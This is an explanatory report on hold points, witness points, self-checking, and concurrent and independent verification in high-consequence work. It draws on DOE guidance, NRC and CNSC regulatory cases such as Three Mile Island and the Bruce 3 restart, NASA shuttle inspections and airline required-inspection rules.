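# Hold points, concurrent verification and independent verification in high-consequence procedures

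## What hold points and second checks are

A hold point is a designated step beyond which work may not proceed until a named person or body releases it. In a second check, another qualified person compares someone's work with a written requirement. Nuclear plants, spacecraft builders and aircraft maintainers use both where a mistake would be far worse than the delay and extra labor. Software now has a similar control to the hold point, called an approval gate, where an AI agent's planned action waits for a person's decision.

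Hold points and second checks are easy to confuse because both tend to leave a signature on a form. The terms are also used inconsistently. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) collected the terms that high-hazard industries use for people checking work, and found no agreed meaning even for "double-checking". In health care, it can mean rereading one's own work, going over it with a colleague, or reviewing a colleague's work separately. Staff at a British nuclear operator also differed widely over what the key terms meant and what each check required of them. The terms are easier to tell apart by following one job through several versions.

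### Returning a pump to service

The US Department of Energy (DOE) wrote its *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) for the contractors who run its facilities. DOE has since archived the guide, but it is still the Department's fullest explanation of why a second check should work. One example in the guide is a safety system with two redundant pumps that discharge into a common header, so that either can do the work if the other fails.

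Suppose mechanics have just fitted a new seal to pump A. Before they started, operators shut the pump's suction and discharge valves, opened a drain, opened the electrical breaker and hung danger tags on everything they had moved. Someone must now remove the tags, close the drain, open the two valves, set a small cooling-water valve three turns open, close the breaker and leave the control switch in automatic. Pump B looks identical and stands a few metres away. After the job, pump A will sit idle until an emergency starts it.

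The person who does this work is the performer. Suppose he works alone, nobody checks him, and he leaves the discharge valve shut. The mistake has no immediate effect, and a test may not expose it, because operators can run a pump in recirculation, sending water round a loop that bypasses the main flow path. DOE notes that good discharge pressure during recirculation does not prove that the main flow-path valves are positioned correctly, though a full-flow test can. The log will then show two pumps available when the plant has only one. The performer could have made the mistake by misreading the procedure or a label, picking the wrong equipment, or turning the valve the wrong way. A mechanic could also have moved a valve inside the tagged area during the repair, which is one reason DOE wants a second check whenever important equipment returns to service.

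The least demanding improvement is self-checking, which needs no extra person. Watson and Sides quote the description in DOE's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), in which the performer thinks about the intended action, works out what should happen, acts, and then confirms the result. Bruce Power, a Canadian nuclear operator, teaches the habit with a light switch. In the script for the exercise, *Human Performance (HU) tools DLA*, a manager repeats the instruction back, walks to the switch, confirms that it belongs to the right room, touches it, pauses in case there is a reason not to go on, turns it on and reports. At the pump, the touch and the pause give the performer a moment to notice that the label under his hand reads B. They help much less if he misread the procedure earlier, because he is then checking the valve against his own misreading.

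Bruce Power's trainees next operate the light switch while a colleague confirms each move, which the industry calls a peer check. Concurrent verification, which DOE calls concurrent dual verification, is stricter. A second qualified person, the verifier, joins the performer before anyone touches the component. They each identify it and agree on the action, and the verifier watches the performer carry it out. This suits the cooling-water valve on pump A, which the performer sets by closing it and counting three turns open. The verifier has to watch that count, because repeating it later would mean closing the valve and losing the setting she came to check. She can also stop the performer if he reaches for pump B's valve by mistake.

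DOE describes a verifier who watches an operator read the step, check the label, operate the component and mark the step complete, and who then naturally assumes that he did it correctly. Independent verification avoids this by keeping the verifier away until the performer has finished. She then works through the procedure alone, finding each component by its label and checking its position for herself. If she finds the discharge valve shut where the procedure requires it open, she leaves it shut and calls the supervisor, since the mistake might be hers.

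The separation has to keep the verifier from hearing the performer's account of the work as well as from watching him do it. If he meets her at the door and tells her that everything is open and only her initials are missing, she is making a primed check, since she knows in advance what he expects her to find. Watson and Sides list this as a common cause of poor checking, because a checker with a false expectation is likely to miss the error. If she signs without going to the pump, she is co-signing. In every case, the form shows two sets of initials beside the valve.

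The short official definitions leave out much of this. DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), an order that DOE approved in August, defines independent verification as "checking, by a separate qualified person" that an operation or position meets established criteria. The definition does not mention time or distance, so someone standing next to the performer could satisfy it. In concurrent dual verification, the verifier "independently observes and/or confirms" the operation, which read loosely means that watching is enough. The heading over the requirements reads "Interdependent Verification and Concurrent Dual Verification", but "Interdependent" is surely a slip for "Independent", since three of the five items beneath it concern independent verification and the other two concern concurrent dual verification. From here on, independent verification means the full version, with the verifier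 separated from the action in both time and place.

### Hold points, witness points and permission

A hold point would prevent the shift from relying on pump A before the verifier has checked it. The procedure's author puts a stop before the line "declare pump A available" and names the shift supervisor as the person who can release it. Until she does, the pump is recorded as unavailable, even if the work looks finished.

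In its guide for procedure writers, DOE (1992) defined a hold point as a place where users wait until certain conditions exist, or until someone has given an approval or received a notification. (DOE cancelled the guide in 2015, according to EFCOG (2019), a document from a group of its contractors.) The definition is broad enough to include waiting for a tank to cool, which involves no second person. A worked example in the guide, DOE's *Action and hold point verification sign off in the same action step* (1992), is closer to the usual sense. In it, the performer tightens head bolts with the torque wrench set at 90 foot-pounds, and a quality assurance inspector signs at the same step.

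An inspector's signature can signify verification and permission. Verification means comparing a state with a criterion, such as checking that the discharge valve is open as the procedure requires. Permission is the authority to continue. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines the two in *Appendix B to Part 50*, its quality assurance rules for power reactors. At a mandatory inspection hold point, a designated representative must witness or inspect the work, and the work may not continue without that representative's consent. The NRC's rule for storing spent fuel uses almost the same words.

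Permission and verification can be separate. When Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, lifts a regulatory hold point, different people handle each. The licensee submits documents to show that it has completed the work, the regulator's staff pass these on with a recommendation, and only the Commission or a designated officer can let the licensee proceed. In the pump example, the verifier cannot declare the pump available even after finding every valve correct. That authority belongs to the supervisor, who may not have seen the valves herself. Her release is then only as reliable as the evidence she looked at. If she signs just because the shift ends in five minutes, her signature still satisfies the hold point, even though she has verified nothing.

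A witness point is weaker than a hold point. In Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, from an Australian builder's quality manual, nobody may pass a hold point without authorisation, but at a witness point the assigned party is invited to inspect and later work may proceed whether or not they do. Usage in the trades varies. On the American Welding Society's forum, thirdeye (2004) took a witness point to be a step where inspection and acceptance are still compulsory, but fabrication may continue before the inspection as long as the later work does not obstruct it. Anyone who finds the term in a contract would therefore need to check which meaning the parties intended. This report uses Hutchies' meaning.

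Three questions separate the terms.

| | When does it come? | Does it stop the work? | What does the checker know of the performer's action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | Before, during and after the action | Only for the performer's own pause | Everything, since performer and checker are one person |
| Concurrent verification | Before and during the action | Briefly: the performer waits until both agree | She sees all of it, after identifying the component for herself |
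| Independent verification | After the action | Not by itself | Ideally nothing beyond what the procedure required |
| Hold point | Before the next step | Yes, until release | Whatever the person releasing it chooses, or has a duty, to look at |
| Witness point | During the step | No | Whatever the inspector sees, if one comes |

### Preventing an error and finding one

Watson and Sides noticed that people also confuse checks meant to prevent an error with checks meant to reveal one. A verifier can prevent an error by confirming that the performer's hand is on the right valve before the performer turns anything. A verifier who arrives an hour later can only find the error, and finding it helps only if someone can still correct it before it does harm.

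For the shut discharge valve, an independent check later in the same shift is usually good enough. The error produces no immediate sign, but it can be corrected at any time before the pump is needed in an emergency. Waiting therefore adds little risk, and it allows the check to be done by someone the performer has not influenced.

Independent verification can miss an error in the order of steps, because the finished state may show no trace of it. Suppose the performer opens the suction valve before closing the drain. Water runs onto the floor, and in a nuclear plant it may be contaminated. He notices, closes the drain and carries on. An hour later, the verifier finds every valve in its required position, so her independent check neither prevents the spill nor detects the error. DOE gives the example of a bolted cover that will be damaged unless the bolts are tightened to a set torque in a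 set sequence. It asks for concurrent verification there because nobody can tell from the tightened cover what sequence was used.

When an action cannot be undone, checking it beforehand matters more than keeping the verifier fully independent. For example, a misplaced jumper, which is a temporary wire that bypasses part of a circuit, can immediately shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system. A later check cannot undo that, so DOE wants the verifier to check the intended action before the performer takes it, even though this makes the verifier less independent.

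The same check can come after one action and before another. Suppose the plant plans to take pump B out for repair as soon as pump A is available. The independent check of A's valves comes after A's alignment, so it can find an error in the discharge valve's position but not prevent it. The check comes before pump B is isolated only if a hold point makes the crew at pump B wait for the result. The hold point provides no information about the valves, but it keeps the crew from isolating pump B before the check is done, so an error that the verifier finds in time never leaves the plant with no pump. If the crew isolates pump B early, the same check, however careful, can find the error only after it has left the plant with no pump.

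This is also why a hold point in the wrong place gives little protection. If it comes after the isolation of pump B, the exposure has already begun by the time the supervisor releases the hold, however carefully they review the evidence.

### Failing separately

DOE's case for the second person rests on one sentence: any operator can make a mistake, but it is unlikely that two will "independently make the same mistake". That argument depends almost entirely on the word "independently". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the performer leaves a valve in the wrong position in one job out of 100, and the verifier misses one wrong valve in ten. If the verifier's misses are unrelated to the cause of the performer's errors, one job in 1,000 ends with a wrong valve. If whatever misleads the performer always misleads the verifier too, the figure stays at one in 100. Dependence is the degree to which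 one person's failure makes the next person's more likely.

Checking later and away from the performer removes some of the performer's influence, because a verifier who never saw him at work cannot pick up his confidence. But she may still read the same bad label in the same poor light, and verification, as DOE defines it, only compares a state with the criteria. If the drawing has two valves the wrong way round, performer and verifier can both follow it and agree on the wrong answer. DOE's advice for tagging work does not prevent this, since it has the verifier use the same procedures, drawings and labels as the performer. Watson and Sides recommend different information sources where a check has to be independent. The same drawing is enough to check whether the performer followed it, but the verifier needs a different source to check whether the drawing is right.

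A second check helps only to the extent that it can fail independently of the first. A hold point helps only to the extent that the person releasing it learns something the performer could not have got wrong in the same way. It is much less certain how often this happens in practice than one might expect from the number of signature boxes. Watson and Sides found plenty of confidence in second checks across high-hazard industries but very little evidence to support it, and they note cases in which one person working alone does better than two.

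## How nuclear and aerospace work is stopped and released

A releaser at a hold point relies on what someone has written down for them to check, which may be only one line in a procedure. DOE's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992) places the words "Hold Point" above the instruction in its torque-wrench step. DOE lets procedure writers assign hold points to quality assurance inspectors, health physicists (radiation protection specialists), engineers or other inspectors. The choice matters because a quality inspector can confirm a wrench setting but may not know whether the radiation level in the room makes it safe to continue.

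A good sign-off can be narrow, as in DOE's sample form for recording readings. One row gives a required pressure of 290 pounds per square inch and an acceptable range of 285 to 295, followed by spaces for the value found, the value left and a set of initials. The initials mean only that the gauge read within the range at that moment, not that the gauge was accurate or that the system is fit to run. But two people looking at the same row would agree on whether the reading passed, which they might not if they had to confirm that the pressure was "satisfactory".

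Criterion X, the inspection clause in the NRC's Appendix B, bars people from inspecting their own work. A plant that uses mandatory hold points must mark them in the appropriate documents. If work can't be properly inspected once it is finished, the plant must monitor the methods, equipment and people while the work is going on. If neither inspection nor monitoring is enough alone, the plant must use both.

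An episode at Bruce Power, a Canadian operator subject to different rules, shows why that matters. The company is building a temporary replacement for the emergency water system at its Bruce B station. The piping has to survive an earthquake, so workers drill holes in concrete, set a steel anchor in each one and bolt a baseplate on top. In March 2025 a whistleblower told the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) that workers had installed some anchors wrongly because the work package had at first left out the manufacturer's instructions. According to the CNSC's *Status Report on Power Reactors* (2026), Bruce Power's main quality check was whether the nut on each anchor had reached the specified torque. CNSC staff checked a selection of the records and found the torque values in order, but they could not tell whether the anchors complied with the instructions because the baseplates covered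 the relevant features.

Bruce Power's engineers studied the anchors and concluded in December 2025 that some needed repair or replacement but a full inspection was unnecessary. CNSC staff did not accept this because the engineers had relied mainly on field measurements and judgement and had not taken plates off to look. In March 2026 Bruce Power removed more plates and asked the manufacturer, Hilti, how to install the anchors properly. Hilti said that besides applying the right torque, installers had to clear the dust from each hole before setting the anchor, then look for a red mark on the thread that shows the anchor is deep enough. Workers had not done this consistently, and some anchors failed a visual examination. Bruce Power withdrew its engineers' evaluation and extended the inspection to all of the project's roughly 580 anchors.

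The anchors could have been wrong even if every torque signature was accurate, so more signatures at the same step would not have helped much. The useful place for a hold point was before the baseplate went on, when an inspector could still have seen the hole and the red mark.

### When silence passed for a release

A well-placed hold point can still fail if workers do not notice that they have reached it or do not know what ends it. Both failures occurred during work with radioactive material at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Jefferson Lab, another DOE laboratory, described the two events in an August 2015 notice, *Understanding the Importance of Hold Points*.

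In the first, a technologist found alpha contamination above 10,000 counts per minute in a fume hood, a ventilated enclosure for hazardous work. At that level, work had to stop and people had to be told. A health physicist confirmed the reading and put barrier tape across the opening, and the two of them reported it to management. The hold point had worked so far. Then the technologist, the person responsible for the work and the program manager went to look at the hood. They worried that the contamination might spread if left over the weekend, so someone applied a decontamination gel.

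Nobody had discussed whether any work document allowed this. The gel may have carried contamination onto the floor and from there out of the laboratory, which people could leave without checking their shoes. The review and the corrective actions disrupted operations for weeks.

The group's worry about the weekend was reasonable, but they wrongly assumed that a discussion among the right people counted as a release. Jefferson Lab traces the decision to that assumption and to the absence of any spoken objection to the gel. The person with authority was present and everyone had talked about the risk, so each person could easily have thought that someone else had settled whether the work was permitted.

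The second event involved a light fixture inside a glovebox, a sealed box that workers reach into through built-in gloves. A health physicist, technologists and several material handlers wrote the work permit together and included hold-point values. At a briefing that afternoon, they went over the values and the instruction to stop and contact the health physicist if they reached one. Work began within an hour or so. The technologist's survey showed a level above one of the values, but nobody on the job remembered what the value was, and they finished the work. They learned that they had exceeded a hold point only when the senior handlers visited the health physicist afterwards and happened to mention the contamination levels.

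Jefferson Lab advises writing hold points clearly, making sure that people understand them, and settling before the work what counts as approval to resume, what limits come with it and what criteria must be met. That would have helped at the fume hood, but less at the glovebox, where everyone had forgotten the numerical limit even though the investigators found that they had properly understood the hold point. Another briefing might well have failed too, since the last one had been about an hour earlier. A better remedy would be to print the limit beside the blank where the technologist enters the reading, as DOE does with its pressure range, or to set the instrument to sound an alarm at that level.

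So a release needs a named releaser, because in a group it's easy for nobody to decide. It also needs an explicit act, such as a signature or a spoken "you may apply the gel", that can't be confused with a pause in conversation. The releaser has to compare the situation with a stated criterion, or the release shows only that someone felt comfortable. The trigger has to be in front of the worker when they take the measurement. These lessons come from two events, and there is no count of how many other hold points at Livermore worked as intended, so they show how a release can fail but not how often.

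The release should also state what it permits. Cleaning the hood and resuming the original work carried different risks, and permission for one would not have covered the other.

### Restarting Bruce 3

A hold point can also stop an entire reactor. The CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments* lists four for a refurbished unit. The operator needs approval before loading fuel, before removing the guaranteed shutdown state and starting the reactor, before exceeding 1% of full power, and before exceeding 35%. In the guaranteed shutdown state, physical measures such as a neutron absorber dissolved in the moderator keep a fuelled reactor from starting. Each release therefore introduces a hazard or greatly increases one. Without fuel there can be no chain reaction, and at very low power the operators can study how the core behaves while it produces little heat.

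These stops have legal force because they rest on a condition of the operating licence. CNSC staff proposed that condition when the present Bruce licence was under consideration. The Commission has delegated the power to release the stops to the CNSC's Executive Vice-President and Chief Regulatory Operations Officer, Ramzi Jammal.

CNSC's *Regulatory hold points* explains that staff based at the site carry out inspections, technical reviews and monitoring. They use these, along with the completion assurance documentation that the operator submits for each hold point, in forming their recommendation. According to CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart*, staff have to confirm that the people and processes that will run the plant are ready, as well as the equipment.

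Bruce Power took Unit 3 offline in March 2023 to replace its main components, including the steam generators and the tubes that hold the fuel. It applied for release from the first hold point on 9 October 2025. CNSC staff dated their assessment 15 February 2026, and the consent followed the next day. Jammal (2026), in *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 1*, cited the staff's conclusion that the company had met all the prerequisites, named the licence condition that gave him authority, and wrote that "fuel may now be loaded into Unit 3". The two-paragraph letter contains everything the group at the fume hood lacked except the criteria, for which it refers to prerequisites the CNSC had already established.

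Operators then loaded 5,760 bundles into the 480 fuel channels, finishing on 7 March (Bruce Power, 2026). Jammal released the reactor from its guaranteed shutdown state on 6 May, in the *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 2* (2026). The *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 3* (2026) followed on 21 May and the *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 4* (2026) on 2 June. Bruce Power had reconnected the unit to Ontario's grid by 4 June (World Nuclear News, *Refurbished Bruce unit back on the grid*, 2026). The unit officially returned to service a few days later, more than seven months early (World Nuclear News, *Renewed Bruce 3 back in service*, 2026).

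| Hold point | Bruce Power's request | Staff assessment | Release | Days from request to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading fuel | 9 October 2025 | 15 February 2026 | 16 February 2026 | 130 |
| Leaving the guaranteed shutdown state | 30 January 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 96 |
| Exceeding 1% power | 12 February 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 98 |
| Exceeding 35% power | 16 March 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 78 |

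Bruce Power asked to go above 1% power four days before it had permission to load fuel. That request cannot have contained results from a running reactor, so it must have opened a review that the company completed with evidence as work progressed. This makes sense for a project of this size, because staff can plan their inspections around the schedule and the operator does not have to sit idle for three months at each stop.

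The number of days between request and release is therefore also a poor measure of scrutiny. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which runs the Darlington station, applied on 22 August 2025 to load fuel into its refurbished Unit 4 and enclosed the completion assurance document. Jammal consented six days later in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* (2025). CNSC staff had presumably done most of their checking before the request arrived, so the wait for Bruce 3, which was twenty times as long, does not show that it received twenty times as much attention.

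For the last two releases at Bruce 3, the staff assessment and Jammal's letter have the same date. The matching dates do not show whether he had followed the review for weeks and had no questions left, or signed within minutes without reading the assessment. Either way, the staff did the checking that could find a fault in the reactor. Jammal's signature added permission and one identifiable person to answer for it. Whether it added any further verification depends on what he asked the staff before signing, which the letters do not record.

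The letters also do not show how many problems the hold points caught. If inspectors had found problems and Bruce Power had fixed them, the letters would still record the same four consents, perhaps at later dates. The early finish suggests that the regulator did not greatly delay the project, but that could be true whether its review was superficial or was thorough and ran alongside the work.

CNSC's rules for commissioning, the program of tests that brings a reactor into service, give some protection against a superficial review. They require the operator to document the technical basis of its acceptance criteria before a test, and advise that safety criteria should not change during the test. If a result falls outside the criteria, the people running the tests have to resolve the problem and get approval before they continue. Setting the criteria first is important because a team that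 has just seen a pump deliver 94% of its expected flow, with the startup crew waiting, will find it hard to judge impartially whether 94% is enough.

There are no more regulatory hold points above 35% power. At Darlington, OPG instead had to report on the activities between 35% and full power after completing them. Such a report can reveal a problem only after the reactor has been running at full power.

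### Moving conditions to a later hold point

OPG is also building a new reactor at Darlington, a small boiling-water design called the BWRX-300. CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for new reactor facilities* sets out the three hold points in the construction licence. The first is before the foundation of the reactor building, the second before the installation of the reactor pressure vessel, and the third before full-scale testing without fuel. Foundation work is hard to undo once a building stands on it, so it is a natural place for the first stop.

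OPG asked for that release on 25 March 2026, and CNSC staff finished their assessment two days later. Jammal (2026) consented on 30 March in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1*, citing the staff's conclusion that OPG had met all the Commission's prerequisites. Just over three weeks later, a crane lowered the base of the building into its shaft.

According to the CNSC status report from May, five commitments moved from the first hold point to the second before the release. The letter does not mention this. The two documents are consistent if "all the pre-requisites" means everything still on the first list on 30 March. The change may have been sensible, since a commitment about the pressure vessel, for instance, need not delay the concrete. But if any of the five concerned the foundation, the deferral let the work go ahead before that commitment was met,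 and the hold point lost part of its purpose.

Deferral is an easy way to weaken a hold point without anyone breaking a rule. As the date approaches, items move off its list and accumulate at the next hold point. The regulator's published count for late April showed 53 commitments open at the second hold point and eight at the third. OPG's target for the second was the third quarter of 2027, so a large number at that stage is no cause for alarm. An outsider would want to know who can move an item, and whether that person has to explain why the work can safely proceed without it.

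### Inspection points on the space shuttle

NASA also had to decide what belonged on the list, with many more items to consider. A government mandatory inspection point is a step in manufacturing or maintenance at which a contractor must let a government inspector examine or witness the work. NASA has chosen these points mainly by whether a feature's failure could kill someone or end the mission. The contractor's own inspectors check far more of the work, and the government inspection points add a second check on the most dangerous parts.

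NASA can delegate mandatory inspections to another agency. In November 1996 it gave the Defense Contract Management Agency oversight of the shuttle's bolt catchers, which trapped parts of the bolts that fired when the boosters separated. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the letter of delegation required the defense agency to carry out the mandatory inspections, identify manufacturing deficiencies and keep the inspection records. An inspection point needs an inspector with clear instructions to attend, but NASA sent the letter about a year after the manufacturer, Summa, had received its first order.

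The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked at these inspections after the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Its criticisms are among the observations in chapter 10 of its *Report Volume I* (2003), which the board described as not directly related to the accident but as possible "weak signals" of future problems. The board did not blame the accident on a missed inspection point.

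NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, handed operations to a contractor and reduced its own safety oversight. The board faulted the agency for shrinking its quality assurance program during this period, Warwick reported for the aviation publication FlightGlobal. The board also criticized NASA for not adapting its inspections as the orbiters aged. "As aircraft age, inspection points change", said Stephen Turcotte, a board member.

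Restoring the old number of inspections would not have answered this second criticism. A list that engineers draw up for a new vehicle reflects what they expect to go wrong with a new vehicle. Twenty years later, the wiring has chafed and the metal has corroded in places nobody thought to list. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independently led, bottom-up review of the whole inspection program at Kennedy Space Center, and a responsive system for adding and deleting mandatory inspections. Deleting inspections that no longer matter gives inspectors more time for the ones that do.

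### Holding a countdown

Launch teams schedule some stops before they know whether there will be a problem. In a built-in hold, the countdown clock stops at a set point for a planned time, during which the team can catch up on late work or investigate a doubtful reading. NASA therefore uses two clocks. "L minus" is the real time left until the planned liftoff, while "T minus" follows the sequence of tasks and stops during a hold. Because the schedule already includes the pause, a controller who needs ten more minutes can take them from the hold without delaying the launch.

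The last planned hold in a shuttle countdown came at T minus nine minutes. Before the clock restarted, the launch director polled the people responsible for each part of the launch, and each answered "go" or "no-go". The director had to hear an answer from every position, so silence did not count as consent, and everyone knew who gave the final permission. Written launch commit criteria set limits for conditions such as wind, temperature and tank pressure well before launch day.

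A poll is weaker as a check because it is taken aloud, so each person hears the earlier answers before giving their own. A controller with a reading clearly outside the limits can still say "no-go", but one with only a vague doubt may find that harder after a long run of "go". The poll is therefore better at collecting decisions people have already made than at prompting them to look again.

After that hold, the shuttle team relied on a computer called the ground launch sequencer. It compared a large number of measurements with their limits and could stop the count by itself, because people could not have read the instruments and reacted fast enough in the final minutes. This solved the glovebox problem, since nobody had to remember a trigger value. But the sequencer could only check measurable quantities whose limits engineers had identified in advance, so people still had to judge anything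 unexpected before the count resumed.

### Required inspections on aircraft

US rules require each airline to decide in advance which maintenance jobs a second person must inspect. Under 14 CFR 121.369, the airline's maintenance manual must list these "required inspections", including at least those for work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts.

The companion rule, 14 CFR 121.371, bars people from performing a required inspection on their own work. The inspector must be trained, qualified and authorized for the task, and must be supervised by an inspection unit while doing it. An experienced mechanic who knows the aircraft still has to meet these requirements to inspect a colleague's work.

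Two other provisions in 121.369 address risks that a definition of independence would not cover. The manual must contain procedures that prevent anyone from overruling an inspector's decision except the inspection unit's supervisors or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance. Without them, a maintenance supervisor with a full flight waiting could reverse an inspector's refusal. The manual must also ensure that any inspection interrupted by a shift change is completed before the aircraft returns to service. Otherwise, the incoming shift may find a nearly finished job and assume that the inspector has already checked it.

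The European rule, in Part-145 of Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014, requires a maintenance organization to use an "error-capturing method" after every critical maintenance task, meaning work in which a mistake could directly endanger the flight. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes independent inspection as one such method. A qualified person who did not do the task inspects it and attests that it is satisfactory. Certifying staff, rather than that person, issue the certificate that releases the aircraft to service. This separates verification from permission more clearly than a single inspector's signature would.

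EASA's guidance makes an exception for unforeseen cases in which only one qualified person is available. The person who did the work may then inspect it again and record the reinspection. This is better than no further check, particularly if some time has passed, because the mechanic may notice a slip such as a missing locking pin. Like any self-check, though, it offers much less protection if the mechanic misunderstood how the parts fit together.

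## How nuclear operators carry out concurrent and independent verification

American nuclear plants' rules on second checks stem largely from two closed valves at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the unit lost the main supply of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. But a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines, so no water could reach the steam generators. The operators took eight minutes to realize this and open the valves.

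Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that crews made no systematic check of the plant's status or valve line-up at shift changes, so one crew could pass the error to the next without either knowing. The closed valves did less harm than a relief valve that stuck open and let coolant drain away for more than two hours, but anyone who checked them before the accident could have found the error.

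The Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed verification in item I.C.6 of NUREG-0737, the safety plan it published in November 1980. *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) gives the main terms. When equipment important to safety returns to service, a second qualified operator should verify that it is properly aligned. The plant may run a functional test instead, but only if the test is safe and can prove that every valve and switch involved is in the right position. A second qualified person should also check tagging, unless that would involve significant radiation exposure.

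The rule did not end the errors, which the regulator said in the notice were still happening "at an excessive rate". One case, at Turkey Point in Florida, closely resembled Three Mile Island. The plant's two reactors shared three steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. In April 1983 pump A was out for maintenance, so Unit 3, which was at full power, depended on pumps B and C. Workers were installing new steam lines to the pumps, and an operator was told to verify that the valves in the new lines were shut and to hang two tags on them. The tags ended up on the old lines, whose valves were then closed, leaving pumps B and C without steam. The same operator realized what had happened five days later.

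The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 84-58* (1984) describes cases of work on the wrong reactor, the wrong system or the wrong one of two redundant sets of equipment, in which nobody had made an independent check. The regulator had at least 50 other reports of such events. It attributed most of them to people misidentifying equipment, and named poor verification as a contributing factor in only some.

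The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in its notice on verification that proper independent verification could have prevented many of the events that had led to serious enforcement action since 1979. The six examples it attached support this only in part. Turkey Point fits well, as does Dresden Unit 2, where staff left a gauge's vent and isolation valves open for more than five weeks. But at Arkansas Nuclear One, three quarterly battery tests in a row gave values outside the limits and nobody corrected the problem. The procedure listed the limits but didn't make clear that a reading outside them was a failure, so a second person using the same procedure might easily have signed off on the results too.

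Some people in the industry objected that independent verification took too much time and showed a lack of confidence in operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission called this "shortsighted", since even the best operators make an occasional error. That is a good reply to the second complaint, because a rule that applies to everyone who moves a safety valve does not imply distrust of any one operator. The complaint about time is harder to dismiss. The notice contains no figures for how long the checks take or how many errors they catch, and ten years later the regulator was still reviewing verifications that had failed. A better reply is to check fewer things, and the guide that DOE wrote for its own facilities in 1993 gives the fullest advice on choosing them.

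### Choosing what to check

The DOE guide treats which equipment to verify separately from when to verify it. It asks each facility to choose the equipment by analyzing what would happen if someone left it in the wrong position. Nuclear safety equipment is the obvious candidate, but fire-fighting water, fume hoods and emergency generators also qualify because they protect people or the environment. Equipment critical to the facility's output qualifies too, to avoid an unplanned shutdown.

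Some equipment that looks unimportant also belongs on the list. Moving a valve in an ordinary system can trigger a safety system connected to it. Any breaker or valve also has a safety function when it is part of a lockout, which uses locks or tags to keep electricity, pressure or hazardous material away from workers. For example, an office lighting breaker usually needs no second check, but it does when an electrician is about to work on the wires.

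DOE then allows three grounds for exempting a component, each subject to the operations supervisor's approval.

- **The error would have no effect on the system.** A cooling system may work perfectly well with an air vent or drain valve out of position.
- **An operator would know of the error immediately.** This requires an alarm or a reliable indicator. Position lights alone are not enough to justify the exemption, which is easy to understand after Three Mile Island.
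- **The verifier would receive a significant exposure to radiation or hazardous material.** The facility then has to find another way to check, such as a reliable remote reading.

The first ground needs care because an open drain could put contaminated water on the floor even if it doesn't stop the system from cooling. Elsewhere in the guide, DOE lists drain valves among the components that prevent radioactive releases. Someone deciding on an exemption would therefore have to consider every function of the valve, including those unrelated to cooling. Under the third ground, the verifier must still do the check but doesn't have to visit the component. Commercial practice can be looser. In the Callaway Energy Center's *Nuclear Professional & Standards Handbook*, a pocket guide for staff at a nuclear plant in Missouri, supervisors may waive some independent verifications because of radiation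 dose or danger to the verifier.

Operators check equipment at times when it could end up in the wrong state, such as when they take pump A out of service. DOE wants them to check pump B at that point, as well as the tags on pump A. Nobody was supposed to touch pump B, but it now has to do the work alone, and the person isolating pump A may have gone to the wrong pump. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that workers at the Hatch plant in Georgia made this kind of mistake in August 1982. While taking loop B of a cooling-water system out of service, they closed a valve in loop A. Both loops were then unavailable while the reactor was operating, so the system could not have removed the reactor's heat after an accident.

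Return to service is another occasion for verification, even when mechanics have moved nothing by mistake. Testers may have left a valve in its test position. After a long shutdown, it can be hard to tell which procedure set a valve last when several startup procedures cover it. DOE treats a test after maintenance as a separate requirement, which can replace a second check only in limited situations.

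Routine tests and inspections can also catch errors, and they count as independent because they are separate from the work that set the valves. If the tester moves a valve, however, that movement needs its own second check. Inspections also require operators to look at the equipment. At Rancho Seco in California in February 1982, one of two emergency diesel generators was out of action for 29 hours without control room staff knowing, and later that month one of two high-pressure injection pumps was out for 66 hours. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators had been filling in the log sheet for both machines without making sure the entries were accurate.

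### Separate checks and joint checks

For most of these jobs the verifier comes later and works alone. The Callaway Energy Center adds "thought" to time and distance as a third kind of separation. It also bars anyone who made a peer check or a concurrent verification of an action from later acting as its independent verifier. A rule about only time and distance would let a colleague who agreed at nine o'clock that this was the right valve return alone at noon to verify it, with her mind already made up.

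Operators use concurrent verification when a later check would be useless or too late. Callaway uses it for actions whose failure would cause immediate and irreversible harm. DOE also uses it where the finished work doesn't show how it was done, as with the bolted cover.

The two organizations also differ slightly in how the component is identified, and the difference could matter a good deal. DOE has both people identify it for themselves, whereas in Callaway's steps the performer locates it and the verifier concurs. Under the handbook's definition, the two people confirm the component's condition "separately", so a careful crew could satisfy both versions. But if a crew follows the steps literally, the performer will point at a valve and ask the verifier to agree, which primes the verifier's check. It would be safer for the verifier to find the valve on the drawing and read its label before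 the performer gives any sign of which one he has chosen.

A misplaced jumper can shut down equipment, disable a safety system or start a machine that injures someone, and DOE asks for concurrent verification in all these cases. In May 1982, workers at North Anna Unit 2 in Virginia put jumpers in the train A cabinet of the reactor's protection system instead of the train B cabinet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded that this made both trains of two spray systems inoperable. A verifier could have caught the error only by checking which cabinet the workers had opened, because watching them fit the jumpers would have shown nothing wrong.

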